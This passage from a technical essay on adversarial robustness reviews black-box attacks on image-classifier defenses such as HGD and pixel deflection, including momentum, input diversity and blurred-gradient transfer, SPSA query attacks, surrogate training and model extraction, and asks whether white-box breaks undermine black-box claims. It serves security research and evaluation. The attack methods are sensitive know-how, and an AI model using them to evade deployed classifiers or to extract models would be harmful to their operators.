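In the one-step white-box test, the error was less than five points higher than on clean images, so the training seemed to have almost solved the problem. The worst transferred attack raised the error to 40.8%, so the training had helped against transfer, but far less than one would expect from the white-box figures.

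The cause was the training objective. Training minimized the network's loss on whatever image the one-step attack produced, not on the worst image within the budget as intended. The network could reach a low loss by becoming robust or by masking its gradients. In the terms of Uesato and colleagues, masking reduced L̂ by increasing the obscurity.

Several measurements suggest that this is largely what happened. The one-step attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could find on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the trained network. The trained network's gradient was larger on average, so a flat loss surface does not explain the weaker attack. Images computed on the trained network were also less effective against other networks, including undefended ones. On the trained network, a random step followed by one gradient step was more effective than two gradient steps (last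 two columns of the table), so the network's gradient close to a photograph was a worse guide than a random direction.

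## Did the black-box claims survive stronger black-box attacks?

A white-box attacker can reduce HGD's accuracy to 0%, but Liao and colleagues thought black-box attacks mattered more in practice. HGD had the best average score against the transfer attacks in the 2017 contest. A fair test of its black-box robustness needs attackers who have no access to the denoiser. Researchers made such attacks much stronger over the next two years, mainly by making adversarial images depend less on the surrogate.

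### Momentum

HGD had already faced one improved attack in the contest. In the momentum attack, Dong and colleagues keep a running sum g of the gradients from all steps so far and move along its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

The step size α and the projection Π_ε work as they do in PGD. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values prevents a few steps with large gradients from dominating. The factor μ sets how quickly the weight of past gradients shrinks. At μ = 0, the method is ordinary iterative FGSM. At μ = 1, the value that gave the best transfer, all past gradients count equally, so a direction that helps at only one step has little influence.

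Dong and colleagues also attacked several surrogates at once, since an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They averaged the networks' logits and computed one loss from the average. With three surrogates and an undefended Inception v3 as the target, averaging logits succeeded on 87.9% of images, compared with 83.3% for averaging probabilities and 81.9% for averaging losses.

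Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) list their contest entry's official results against individual defenses in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. The attack took ten steps on eight surrogates, four of them adversarially trained. It won the untargeted track by doing best against the defenses overall, but it fooled HGD on only 13.6% of images. The contest's most effective attack on HGD fooled it on 88.2%.

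### Input diversity

All five designers of the random resizing and padding defense also worked on the input diversity paper, which turns the same operation into an attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(T(x^t), y)\right)\right)$$

At each step, T randomly resizes and pads the image with probability p. An image that fools the surrogate only at one exact size and position probably exploits a peculiarity of that network, and the random changes make it harder for the search to settle on such an image. The method resembles expectation over transformation, but it uses a single draw per step and is meant to reduce overfitting to the surrogate.

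Input diversity combines easily with momentum. Xie and colleagues computed attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 15 and tested them on an undefended Inception v4. Iterative FGSM succeeded on 14.8% of images. Adding input diversity raised the success rate to 35.5%, adding momentum raised it to 36.6%, and adding both raised it to 63.9%.

They then recreated the contest's conditions, using the winning entry's eight surrogates and drawing budgets at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. They targeted the top three defenses and three of the organizers' baselines. The combined attack succeeded on 73.0% of images on average, compared with 66.4% for their own run of the winning momentum attack. The table gives the success rates behind these averages.

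| Attack | HGD | iyswim | Anil Thomas | Mean of three baselines | Mean of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 14.0% | 35.6% | 30.9% | 97.9% | 62.4% |
| Momentum | 14.9% | 45.7% | 46.6% | 97.1% | 66.4% |
| Input diversity | 22.7% | 58.4% | 48.0% | 93.2% | 68.1% |
| Both | 20.0% | 69.8% | 64.4% | 94.5% | 73.0% |

The averages measure black-box robustness poorly because all three baselines were also surrogates, so half of the six tests were white-box. Against only the three contest defenses, the combined attack averaged 51.4% and the momentum attack averaged 35.7%.

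That improvement hardly extended to HGD. The combined attack still failed on 80% of images, and adding momentum made input diversity slightly less effective against HGD. The largest gain was against iyswim, which is unsurprising because that defense used random resizing and padding, the same operation as the attack, and its underlying network was one of the surrogates. HGD's black-box claim still looked good in 2018 by the contest's standards.

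### Translation invariance

A team of four, three of whom had helped design HGD, produced a much more effective attack in 2019. Dong and colleagues had noticed that HGD and other defended models rely on different parts of a picture from ordinary networks. They therefore looked for a single change that would still work if the picture moved a few pixels in any direction:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, L\big(T_{ij}(x'), y\big)$$

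T_ij shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j along the other, and the weights w_ij are smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to seven pixels each way, this requires 225 gradients per step. To avoid the cost, Dong and colleagues assume that the gradient at a slightly shifted image is nearly the same as at the original. They can then compute one gradient and average shifted copies of it, which amounts to convolving it with a matrix W of the weights:

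$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big) = W * \nabla_x L(x, y)$$

The convolution replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of its neighbors, so the attack is an existing attack with a blurred gradient. FGSM, for example, becomes x′ = x + ε · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL). The same blur can be added to the momentum and input diversity attacks.

The derivation is less convincing than the results. Dong and colleagues checked that small shifts barely change a network's loss, but not that they leave the gradient in place. If shifts had no effect on the loss at all, the gradient would move with the image. Shifting it back would then give the same gradient every time, so averaging would change nothing. The blur may work simply because smoother changes survive preprocessing better. The contest entry by toshi-k had also smoothed its gradients, and it was one of the two old attacks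 that later worked best against HGD.

Dong and colleagues tested eight defenses at ε = 16 on the contest's 1,000 development images. They ran the iterative attacks for ten steps and used four undefended surrogates together: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. The table gives success rates.

| Attack | HGD | HGD, with blur | Mean of eight defenses | Mean of eight, with blur |
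|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.9% | 29.9% | 21% | 36% |
| Momentum | 38.6% | 73.3% | 46% | 73% |
| Input diversity | 57.7% | 82.6% | 62% | 82% |

The strongest attack fooled HGD on 82.6% of images and was about as successful against the other seven defenses. These included the iyswim entry (81.4%) and two of Guo and colleagues' transformations, JPEG compression (83.4%) and total variation minimization (79.8%). Even with only one surrogate, Inception-ResNet v2, the attack fooled HGD on 58.7% of images.

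The attacker had no access to the denoiser's parameters, made no queries, and used a surrogate without a denoiser. HGD had won the contest against almost exactly this kind of attacker. One difference is that Dong and colleagues chose the shape and size of the blur by measuring success against these same defenses, which a real attacker without queries could not do. This probably mattered little, since the success rate leveled off once the blur reached 15 by 15 pixels.

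The size of the budget matters more. Input diversity without the blur fooled HGD on 57.7% of images in this test but on about 20% in the recreated contest, where the average budget was 10. Dong and colleagues found in their momentum paper that black-box success rose roughly in proportion to the budget. Scaling 57.7% from a budget of 16 down to 10 gives 36%, so the budget can't easily explain the whole difference. The surrogates, the photographs and the frequency of resizing also differed. Every per-pixel test of the blurred attack used ε = 16, so these tests are weak evidence of how HGD would do at ε = 4, the smaller of the two budgets in its designers' tests.

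### Attacking a copy of the defense

None of these attackers trained their own denoiser, so they did not use all the knowledge that the non-interactive definition allows. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had attacked several detectors, which reject suspicious images instead of cleaning them, by training their own versions. They considered this attack worth trying only if an oblivious attack had failed and a white-box attack had succeeded.

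Grosse and colleagues detect adversarial images by retraining the classifier with an extra class for them. On MNIST, adversarial images computed on one copy of the retrained classifier fooled a second copy, trained on different data, 98% of the time, with an average ℓ2 change of 5.3. The same procedure on two undefended networks also succeeded 98% of the time, with an average change of 5.1, so the defense increased the required change by only 4%. A similar detector by Gong and colleagues gave the same results.

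Metzen and colleagues' detector reads the classifier's inner layers. When the attacker had the classifier itself, images that barely fooled one copy of the detector also fooled another copy 84% of the time. Pushing the images further past the decision boundary raised this to 98% but required 28% larger changes.

A fourth detector, by Feinman and colleagues, compares an image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images. The defender used 95% of the training data, and the attacker built a copy of the detector from the other 5%. The attack still worked as well as the white-box version and needed no larger changes to the images, so keeping the detector's data secret gave no extra protection. The detector itself did increase the average change needed, from 2.05 for an undefended network to 3.81, which people could begin to notice.

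All four transfer tests used handwritten digits, so the percentages may not carry over to photographs. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet, for which they trained their own copies of its autoencoders, is more informative because it also worked on CIFAR-10 photographs. Meng and Chen (2017) had argued that it is very difficult to stop an attacker who has the defense's parameters, but MagNet also failed against an attacker without them.

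Even an oblivious attacker, the weakest kind, could get past MagNet by using a different measure of distortion. MagNet had resisted transferred images from the Carlini–Wagner method, which keeps the ℓ2 size of the change small. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L₁-based Adversarial Examples* reports a test of the elastic-net attack (2018), which also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes. About 90% of its images, computed on undefended networks, bypassed MagNet on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% and 52% for the Carlini–Wagner method.

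### Searching with queries

A query attack uses the target's own outputs to guide its search, so it doesn't depend on how closely a surrogate resembles the target. One example is SPSA, the gradient-free method that Uesato and colleagues used against JPEG compression and PixelDefend. For each random pattern v, SPSA queries the target at x + δv and x − δv, where x is the current image and δ is a small step size, and multiplies v by the rate of change in the margin between those two points. The average of these products over many patterns approximates the gradient.

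For example, the three-input model from the discussion of transfer tests has a defended score of 2a − 2b + 3c, but the attacker sees only the scores. If the first pattern is (1, 1, 1), the score changes by 3 for each unit of δ, so the first estimate is (3, 3, 3). For the pattern (1, −1, 1), the score changes by 7 for each unit, so the estimate is (7, −7, 7).

The average of the two is (5, −2, 5), which has the same signs as the true weights. After four queries, the attacker knows to lower a and c and raise b, and a step of 0.05 takes the score from 0.10 to −0.25, as in the white-box attack. Other patterns can be less helpful. If the second pattern had been (1, 1, −1), the average would have been (0, 0, 3), which shows only the effect of c. Averaging over all four patterns (the three above and (1, −1, −1)) recovers the weights exactly.

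A photograph has hundreds of thousands of inputs, so the estimates are much noisier. Uesato and colleagues measured the effect on an undefended ResNet-50 at ε = 2, using 100 images and up to 300 steps. The table compares the classifier's remaining accuracy under SPSA with its accuracy under natural evolution strategies (NES), which draws its patterns from a bell curve, and zeroth-order optimization (ZOO), which changes one input at a time.

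| Estimates per step | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES work almost equally well, and the number of queries matters much more than which one is used. Small images take far fewer queries to attack. On CIFAR-10, SPSA cut an undefended network's accuracy below 5% after 2,048 queries. Uesato and colleagues chose their settings for reliability rather than to save queries, so a careful attacker could use fewer.

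Attackers can also search without estimating a gradient. In a random search, the attacker tries a random change and keeps it if the margin falls. A more elaborate method, 𝒩ATTACK, learns a probability distribution over images near the photograph, so that random draws from the distribution are likely to be adversarial.

If the target returns only labels, small changes to the original photograph usually leave the label unchanged, so the boundary attack starts with an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise. It then takes a random walk along the decision boundary toward the photograph, keeping only steps that leave the image misclassified.

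### How randomness affects queries

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tested 16 models, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, against white-box, transfer, score-based and label-based attacks. The models included ones defended by random resizing and by JPEG compression, but not HGD. Score-based attacks could make up to 20,000 queries per image, which allowed SPSA 100 steps at 200 queries each.

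On CIFAR-10, the same defenses can rank very differently depending on the attack. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8 for four of the eight models. The white-box and transfer columns both use iterative FGSM, and the transfer attack used an adversarially trained network as its surrogate.

| Defense | Clean | White-box | Transfer | SPSA | 𝒩ATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
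| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 58.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 78.7% | 48.6% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 61.1% | 48.6% |

The undefended network and the one trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues have the same accuracy in the transfer test, although the undefended network has no white-box robustness and the trained one has a good deal. A defense's designers could not have learned much from the transfer results. The query attacks separate the two networks about as clearly as the white-box attack does.

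The random self-ensemble, which adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions, is the exception. It kept 78.7% accuracy against the black-box attack SPSA, better than the adversarially trained network, but only 23.5% against the white-box attack. Dong and colleagues suggest that the random predictions make SPSA's estimated gradients useless.

The arithmetic of SPSA supports this explanation. The two queries in each pair get different random draws, so their margins differ even if the change δv has no effect. SPSA divides this difference by 2δ, and since δ was 0.001 in the benchmark, the noise is multiplied by 500. An attacker can average the noise away, but only by making many more queries. With the same number of queries, 𝒩ATTACK lowered accuracy further, to 48.6%, so some of the apparent robustness came from the choice of query attack.

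On ImageNet, random resizing in front of an ordinary Inception v3 did well against score and label attacks. It and another randomized defense were more accurate than the other six models in most of these tests. But other researchers had reduced its accuracy to 1% at ε = 2 in white-box tests. The blurred transfer attack then defeated the contest entry that put random resizing in front of a hardened network. Randomness seems to have helped this defense much more against attackers who needed its outputs than against those who didn't.

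HGD makes no random choices, and its scores change smoothly with the image. Nothing in its design should disrupt SPSA's estimates, so I expect it to do badly against an attacker who can make enough queries.

### Later defenses

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) tested nine defenses from 2018 or later, whose designers had mostly relied on white-box tests. It used attacks built on surrogate models and left out attacks that search by querying the defense, because even a little randomness can stop those.

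Their weaker attacker trains a surrogate on the original training images and labels. The stronger one sends those images to the defended model, replaces the original labels with its answers, and trains a surrogate on the result. The surrogate then learns to imitate the defended model, mistakes included, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the defense works. For each defense, Mahmood and colleagues computed

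$$A = D - V$$

where D is the defended model's accuracy under an attack and V is the accuracy of an undefended network under the same kind of attack. This controls for weak attacks, since a defense gets no credit for images that would not have fooled an ordinary network either.

Seven of the nine defenses improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points under every attack on CIFAR-10, including those where the attacker had all of the training data. Seven also stayed below 25 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, but not the same seven. The defenses that fell below this threshold included two closely related to the defenses from 2017. ComDefend, which compresses and reconstructs an image with neural networks before classification, did about as well as no defense on CIFAR-10 and 8.8 points better on average on Fashion-MNIST. The other, which builds on random resizing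 and padding, did not do significantly better than no defense on either dataset.

Three defenses improved on no defense by more than 25 points at least once. BUZz, designed to resist black-box attacks, runs several classifiers, each with its own secret transformation, and rejects an image unless all of them agree. Against the momentum attack on CIFAR-10, it was 66.7 points better than no defense, but its accuracy on clean images was 17 points lower. "The Odds are Odd", a statistical test for adversarial images, gained 31.9 points against the same attack but averaged a gain of only 2.3 points on Fashion-MNIST. Barrage of Random Transforms, which applies a random series of image transformations, gained more than 25 points only on Fashion-MNIST, where a version with six transformations lowered clean accuracy by 15 points.

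Rejecting images may have helped BUZz and the Odds test because a rejected image comes back without a class label, so the attacker can't use it to train the surrogate. Mahmood and colleagues say they are not trying to show that any defense is broken, and a gain of less than 25 points can still be useful. But that gain is small for defenses that some of the field's main conferences had published as substantial improvements.

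### How often did black-box failure follow?

A defense that failed white-box tests usually failed a good black-box test too. All four detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked through copies failed, and so did MagNet. PixelDefend's accuracy fell to 10% under SPSA, and HGD's fell to 17.4% under the blurred transfer attack. White-box attacks had already defeated or seriously weakened four of the nine defenses that Mahmood and colleagues tested. Three of those four gave little black-box protection on either dataset, and the fourth, the Odds test, gave protection only on CIFAR-10.

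The defenses often failed less completely against black-box attacks than against white-box ones. White-box PGD fooled HGD on every image at ε = 2, while the blurred black-box attack failed on about one image in six even at ε = 16. The random self-ensemble and random resizing had advantages against query attacks, at least with 20,000 queries per image.

These cases are not a random sample of defenses. Carlini and Wagner ran their transfer tests only after a white-box attack had succeeded, so those tests can't show how often defenses that survive white-box attacks fail against black-box ones. Researchers who propose a new attack also have good reason to test it on well-known defenses with public code and to emphasize its successes. For example, the 73.0% average for input diversity was easier to quote than the 20.0% for HGD, which was one entry in a table.

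None of the black-box tests above included pixel deflection, though its low white-box accuracy makes black-box failure likely.

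## Does a white-box break count against a black-box claim?

The attacks that reduced HGD and pixel deflection to 0% accuracy used the classifier's parameters, and the attack on HGD also used the denoiser's. A defender who keeps those parameters private could argue that the attacks are irrelevant. Athalye and Carlini would disagree, and both positions have good arguments.

### Why the break might count

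One argument is that the attacker in the original tests was too weak to be worth defending against. Athalye and Carlini write that security against oblivious attackers "is not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place and try to get around it. Many earlier schemes had this security. Carlini and Wagner defined the oblivious attacker only to show that some defenses failed even against a very weak opponent. Other researchers then adopted that attacker as a standard test, and Carlini and colleagues report that he and Wagner now regret not making their purpose explicit.

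Athalye and Carlini also argue that a black-box attacker may know the method and lack only the exact parameters. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle (1883), which holds that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows how it works. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to black-box claims too, because they think it unreasonable to assume that a defense's algorithm will stay secret. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) also assumes that attackers know the method, because the code of many detectors is public and attackers can infer the details of others or steal them by breaking into a network.

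Kerckhoffs's principle allows some secrets. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace a secret if it leaks, and that an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it. A fixed random vector added to a network's output fails the second requirement, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one to recover the vector.

HGD's denoiser may not count as a secret under the first condition. Its owner can train a new one fairly easily, but the old one may still be useful to an attacker, unlike a cryptographic key that has been replaced. If both denoisers come from the same training procedure, images that fool one may well fool the other. This happened with MagNet, where images computed on 32 autoencoders almost always got past others that the attacker had never seen.

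It also matters whether the attacker or the defender goes first. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) reproduces a list by Ian Goodfellow in which the defender's task is easy if the attacker goes first, because the defender can train on the attacks or design preprocessing to remove them. HGD's designers did both. Once a defense is in use, though, attackers go second and can take as long as they like to respond. A white-box test at least has the attacker go second too.

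Liao and colleagues themselves criticized gradient-masking defenses because they "fail to solve the vulnerability of the models" and only make white-box attacks harder to construct, so they remain open to attacks transferred from other networks. Liao and colleagues did not mask HGD's gradients, but the white-box attacks showed that HGD hadn't removed the vulnerability either.

Athalye and Carlini say that, in their experience, defenses that are weak against white-box attacks tend to be weak against black-box ones. Later test results are mostly consistent with this.

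### How a secret ends

Both groups released their trained models, so those models are not secret. Suppose a company downloads HGD's denoiser and puts it in front of the public Inception v3. An attacker can download the same two networks, run PGD on them offline, and send the resulting images to the company's system. HGD makes no random choices, so the images will have the same effect there. A black-box claim for HGD can therefore apply only to someone who trains a denoiser privately.

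Developers also expose models by shipping them to users. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which 41% of mobile apps that use machine learning did nothing to protect their models. An attacker who installs one of these apps has the model's parameters without breaking into anything.

If the model stays on the owner's server, an attacker can train a substitute on its outputs, as Mahmood and colleagues did. Kurakin and colleagues point out that the attacker can query the target with inputs chosen to reveal its decision boundary instead of ordinary photographs. Training the substitute takes a lot of work at the start, but each attack after that takes little. A direct search with queries avoids that initial work but takes much longer per image.

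Model extraction goes further and tries to recover the parameters themselves. The best-developed methods exploit the way ReLU networks work. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. For a network with one hidden layer, the output is

$$F(x) = \sum_j a_j \max(0,\ w_j^{\top} x + b_j)$$

where w_j and b_j are the weights and bias of unit j, and a_j is the weight that the output gives to that unit. As long as no unit switches on or off, F is linear in x. When x crosses the boundary where unit j switches, the gradient of F changes by a_j w_j in one direction and by −a_j w_j in the other. An attacker who can measure the gradient on both sides learns w_j up to scale, but still has to work out on which side the unit is active. This is the problem of sign recovery, and it becomes harder in deep networks because each layer's signs affect what the attacker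 can learn about the next.

Extraction attacks have improved quickly. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) traces this progress from a 2020 attack by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov. The attack needed the network's raw outputs and a number of queries that grew only polynomially with the network's size, but it took exponential time to recover the signs. Later researchers recovered the signs in polynomial time, and others extended extraction to targets that return only a label. *Normal Alignment* (2026) describes a method that recovers all the signs exactly from labels alone, in polynomial time.

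Attackers still may not be able to extract every network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) shows that a single unit that is almost always on can stop a label-only attack. The attacker needs to see the unit switch off to recover its parameters, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with depth. The paper proposes a way to recover some of these parameters from deeper layers instead.

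HGD's defended model would be hard to copy exactly. It consists of two deep convolutional networks in sequence, and one of them, Inception v3, uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. Label-only extraction of networks with max pooling was still an open problem in 2026. But an attacker probably doesn't need an exact copy, because attacks can transfer from a substitute that resembles the target closely enough. The extraction results therefore matter less for HGD than the older and cruder method of training a substitute on the model's answers.

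### Why a defense might deserve its own attacker

The best argument against counting a white-box break against a black-box claim comes from a guide that Athalye and Carlini helped write the year after their note on HGD and pixel deflection. In the guide, Carlini and colleagues write that an attack paper should evaluate a defense under the threat model its designers state. If the designers claim robustness to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5, an attack that makes small per-pixel changes but exceeds this limit may be useful research, but it "is not a break of the defense".

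The guide also explains that the threat model matters because an experiment must be able to contradict a scientific claim. Without a stated attacker, a defense's claim is often either untestable or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could change the network's weights. Athalye and colleagues had followed a similar rule in their survey of ICLR 2018. In slides for a talk on that work, they count 13 defense papers and describe nine as white-box defenses without a proof of robustness. They examined those nine.

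A claim limited to black-box attacks can still be worth making. Tramèr and colleagues ideally want white-box security, which they call the stronger notion, but describe black-box security as "a reasonable and more tractable goal" for deployed models. They turned to black-box security because earlier attempts to bring strong white-box training to ImageNet had failed. They acknowledge that white-box iterative attacks defeat their own networks, but reply that a black-box attacker can use those attacks only if they transfer reliably. Liao and colleagues could make the same reply about HGD, since they considered white-box attacks less likely in practice.

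The contest report favors denoising in the black-box case, but it isn't independent support for HGD because HGD's designers helped write it. Uesato and colleagues are more credible on this point because they had just reduced HGD's accuracy to 0%. They call much of the reported progress in white-box robustness "illusory", but name HGD and ensemble adversarial training as examples of real progress against black-box attacks. They based this on the 2017 contest.

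Athalye and Carlini thank the two defense papers' lead authors, Aaditya Prakash and Fangzhou Liao, for discussing the defenses, but don't report what either said, so the designers' case has to come from their papers. Three of HGD's designers later helped develop the blurred transfer attack that fooled its contest entry on most images. They evidently didn't regard the contest as settling its black-box security.

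### What real attackers know

The claim that white-box attacks are less likely in practice was mostly an assumption in 2017. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* by surveying 271 people who worked on AI systems in industry. Outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs in only 4.1% of cases, while they had access to the inputs, with or without access to the model, in 34.6%. White-box attacks by outsiders therefore seem much less feasible than black-box ones.

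The same survey is less favorable to the kind of black-box claim that HGD's tests supported. In 32.8% of cases, outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs but had no access to the model or its training data. In only 7.4% of cases, they could submit inputs but see no outputs, as in the 2017 contest. Attackers who can query a system are much more common in this sample than those who must attack it blind, and HGD's tests included no query attacks.

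Query limits could help a defender, though. About 16% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries, and another 16% set no limit. The score-based attacks in the benchmark by Dong, Fu and colleagues used up to 20,000 queries per image, which at most 24% of respondents would have permitted. Nearly half of the respondents said they fine-tuned third-party models. If those models are public, an attacker starts with a good surrogate even when the finished model is private.

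These figures describe what outsiders can reach by ordinary means, and Grosse and colleagues caution that the real exposure may be larger. An employee or an intruder may have more access. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, respond that such access probably points to a bigger security problem than the model's weakness. They examine a published attack in which a doctor or nurse fools a system that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attacker needs the detection model and a large part of the access log. Thirty percent of a week's log is about 24,700 requests, while a physician who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week. Someone on the IT staff might have all this information, but could also bypass the detector.

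Eykholt and colleagues think that such generous assumptions about attackers have made it too hard to publish useful defenses, because a new defense has to be nearly perfect against an attacker who may not exist. A defense that slows an attacker can still be valuable as one layer of a larger system, they argue, because it gives the defender time to respond. Apruzzese and colleagues also defend research on attackers with limited knowledge, while acknowledging that others consider it a violation of Kerckhoffs's principle. They argue that acquiring full knowledge of a system takes substantial resources, and that real attackers choose the working method that requires the fewest.

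They describe the oblivious attacker, without using the term, as someone who knows everything about a model but nothing about its preprocessing, and so has only limited knowledge of the system. This is exactly the attacker in HGD's "white-box" tests. The description makes that attacker sound more realistic than Athalye and Carlini suggest, since a company may use a well-known public classifier without mentioning that it cleans the images first.

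But much of the evidence about real attackers also undermines the value of HGD's own tests. In slides for a 2023 talk on their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations. They also examined phishing pages that a commercial detector was unsure about in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and some of the rest used decades-old tricks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that the most practical attacks on network intrusion detectors are blind changes that require no model and no queries.

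HGD's opponents in 2017 computed gradients, but on other networks. If real attackers rarely compute gradients, then transfer and white-box attacks are both rare, and the argument that researchers worry too much about white-box attacks is also an argument against needing HGD. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reaches roughly this conclusion for many applications, because attacks are unlikely or other measures work better, though it also identifies cases that do need robust models.

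The lack of recorded incidents doesn't prove safety, since victims may not notice or report an attack. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), another survey of practitioners, found some cases of evasion and poisoning in practice, though fewer than ordinary security incidents. Attackers may also turn to gradients once simpler tricks stop working. I take this research as a good reason to study attackers with limited knowledge, but not as evidence that any particular defense stops them.

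### What a break can refute

Some of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish what a paper claimed, what an attack can disprove, and how much an attack should lower our confidence.

If a paper claims white-box security, a white-box attack within the stated budget refutes that claim, and it doesn't matter whether such attackers are common. A white-box break cannot refute a black-box claim, though, because it doesn't show that an attacker with less information could find the same images. For a given budget, the accuracies satisfy

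$$a_{\text{white}} \le a_{\text{black}} \le a_{\text{tested}}$$

Here a_white and a_black are the accuracies under the best white-box and the best black-box attack, and a_tested is the accuracy under the black-box attack that someone ran. For HGD at ε = 2, Uesato and colleagues measured 0% for a_white and 75% for a_tested. So a_black could be anything from 0% to 75%, and the break alone is no reason to rule out the top of that range.

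A strong white-box result would have narrowed the uncertainty about HGD's black-box accuracy. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) justifies attacks with perfect knowledge because they put an upper bound on the damage, even though they may not represent practical cases. For example, if PGD came close to the worst case for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the best black-box attack would leave that network with an accuracy between 45.8%, the white-box result, and 64.2%, the result when the attack was transferred from a similarly trained copy. HGD has no such lower bound, so its black-box claim depends entirely on whether the black-box tests were good enough.

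### How much confidence to lose

A break can lower confidence in a claim without refuting it. Suppose that, before any white-box test, we think a defense has probability q of withstanding a certain kind of black-box attacker. Let p be the share of such black-box-secure defenses that would still fall to a white-box attack. A defense that fails against the black-box attacker must also fail against a white-box one, so after a white-box break the probability becomes

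$$\frac{q\,p}{q\,p + (1 - q)}$$

If q starts at 50%, the result is 47% when p is 0.9 and 17% when p is 0.2. So the break is weak evidence against the black-box claim if secrecy alone often protects a defense, and much stronger evidence if it rarely does.

p depends on what the black-box attacker knows. For an oblivious attacker, it is probably close to 1. HGD, pixel deflection and the stronger input transformations of Guo and colleagues all did well against such attackers in their designers' tests, and all fell to white-box attacks. A white-box break is therefore almost no evidence about security against an oblivious attacker. This argument supports HGD only weakly, because it also shows that such security is easy to get.

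A defense is probably much less likely to hold against an attacker who knows the method and trains a copy of the defended model. The attacker can run the white-box attack on the copy, and the resulting images only have to transfer to a model with the same defense. MagNet and the detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked this way all failed.

Ensemble adversarially trained networks were only an apparent exception. White-box attacks defeated them, but Tramèr and colleagues found that one such network was not vulnerable to images transferred from another, which suggested that keeping the weights secret could protect them. However, the networks had resisted only the transfer attacks that their designers tried. Sangxia Huang's contest attack, computed with the weights of one hardened network, fooled two others on most images.

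None of this gives a precise value for p, since nobody has tested a random sample of defenses both ways. Athalye and Carlini's experience is still relevant evidence, and it should count for more when the attacker can copy the defense than when the attacker doesn't know it is there.

### The answer for HGD

HGD's claim of white-box robustness is false in the ordinary sense of "white-box". If the term means "oblivious", as in the paper's footnote, then Athalye and Carlini's attack went beyond the stated threat model and would not count as a break under the rule in their later guide. But a footnote on the test set is a poor place to withdraw a headline claim, so I think Athalye and Carlini were right to test HGD as a white-box defense.

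The white-box attack couldn't refute the black-box claim. It was also weak evidence about how HGD would hold up against the contest's blind attackers, and Uesato and colleagues could report 0% accuracy and still credit HGD with progress without contradicting themselves. But the break was a serious warning about attackers who train another denoiser from the published description, because they have everything the attack needs except the exact parameters.

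Since 2019, the argument has mattered less at ε = 16, because the blurred transfer attack defeated HGD's contest entry without using a denoiser or any queries. At ε = 4, there is no comparable black-box result, and the white-box break remains one of the main reasons for doubt.

### The answer for pixel deflection

Athalye and Carlini's attack contradicts the argument that attackers can't differentiate through pixel deflection. Both they and Prakash and colleagues gave the attacker the classifier's weights, and the only important thing Athalye and Carlini added was knowledge of the defense.

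That knowledge is hard to keep secret. Pixel deflection has no trained denoiser, and the paper gives its settings, such as the number of pixels and the size of the window, so attackers who have read it can run the same defense. Carlini and colleagues would count the random draws as a legitimate secret, since the defense makes new ones for every image, but the attack succeeded without knowing them in advance.

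A defender could still keep the classifier private. The attacker would then have to attack a surrogate classifier with pixel deflection in front of it and hope that the resulting images transfer. Some might not, but much of the protection would come from hiding the classifier, which would make transfer harder with or without pixel deflection. If the classifier is public, as it was for Prakash and colleagues, an attacker who knows about the defense already has what the white-box attack requires.

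## Can a defense be secure against black-box attackers alone, and how would one show it?

HGD's black-box claim is hard to test because Liao and colleagues never said how much the attacker could know or how many queries the attacker could make. Several later defenses are claimed to be secure only against an attacker with specified limits, so other researchers can test them by looking for the best attack within those limits.

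### Training against public models

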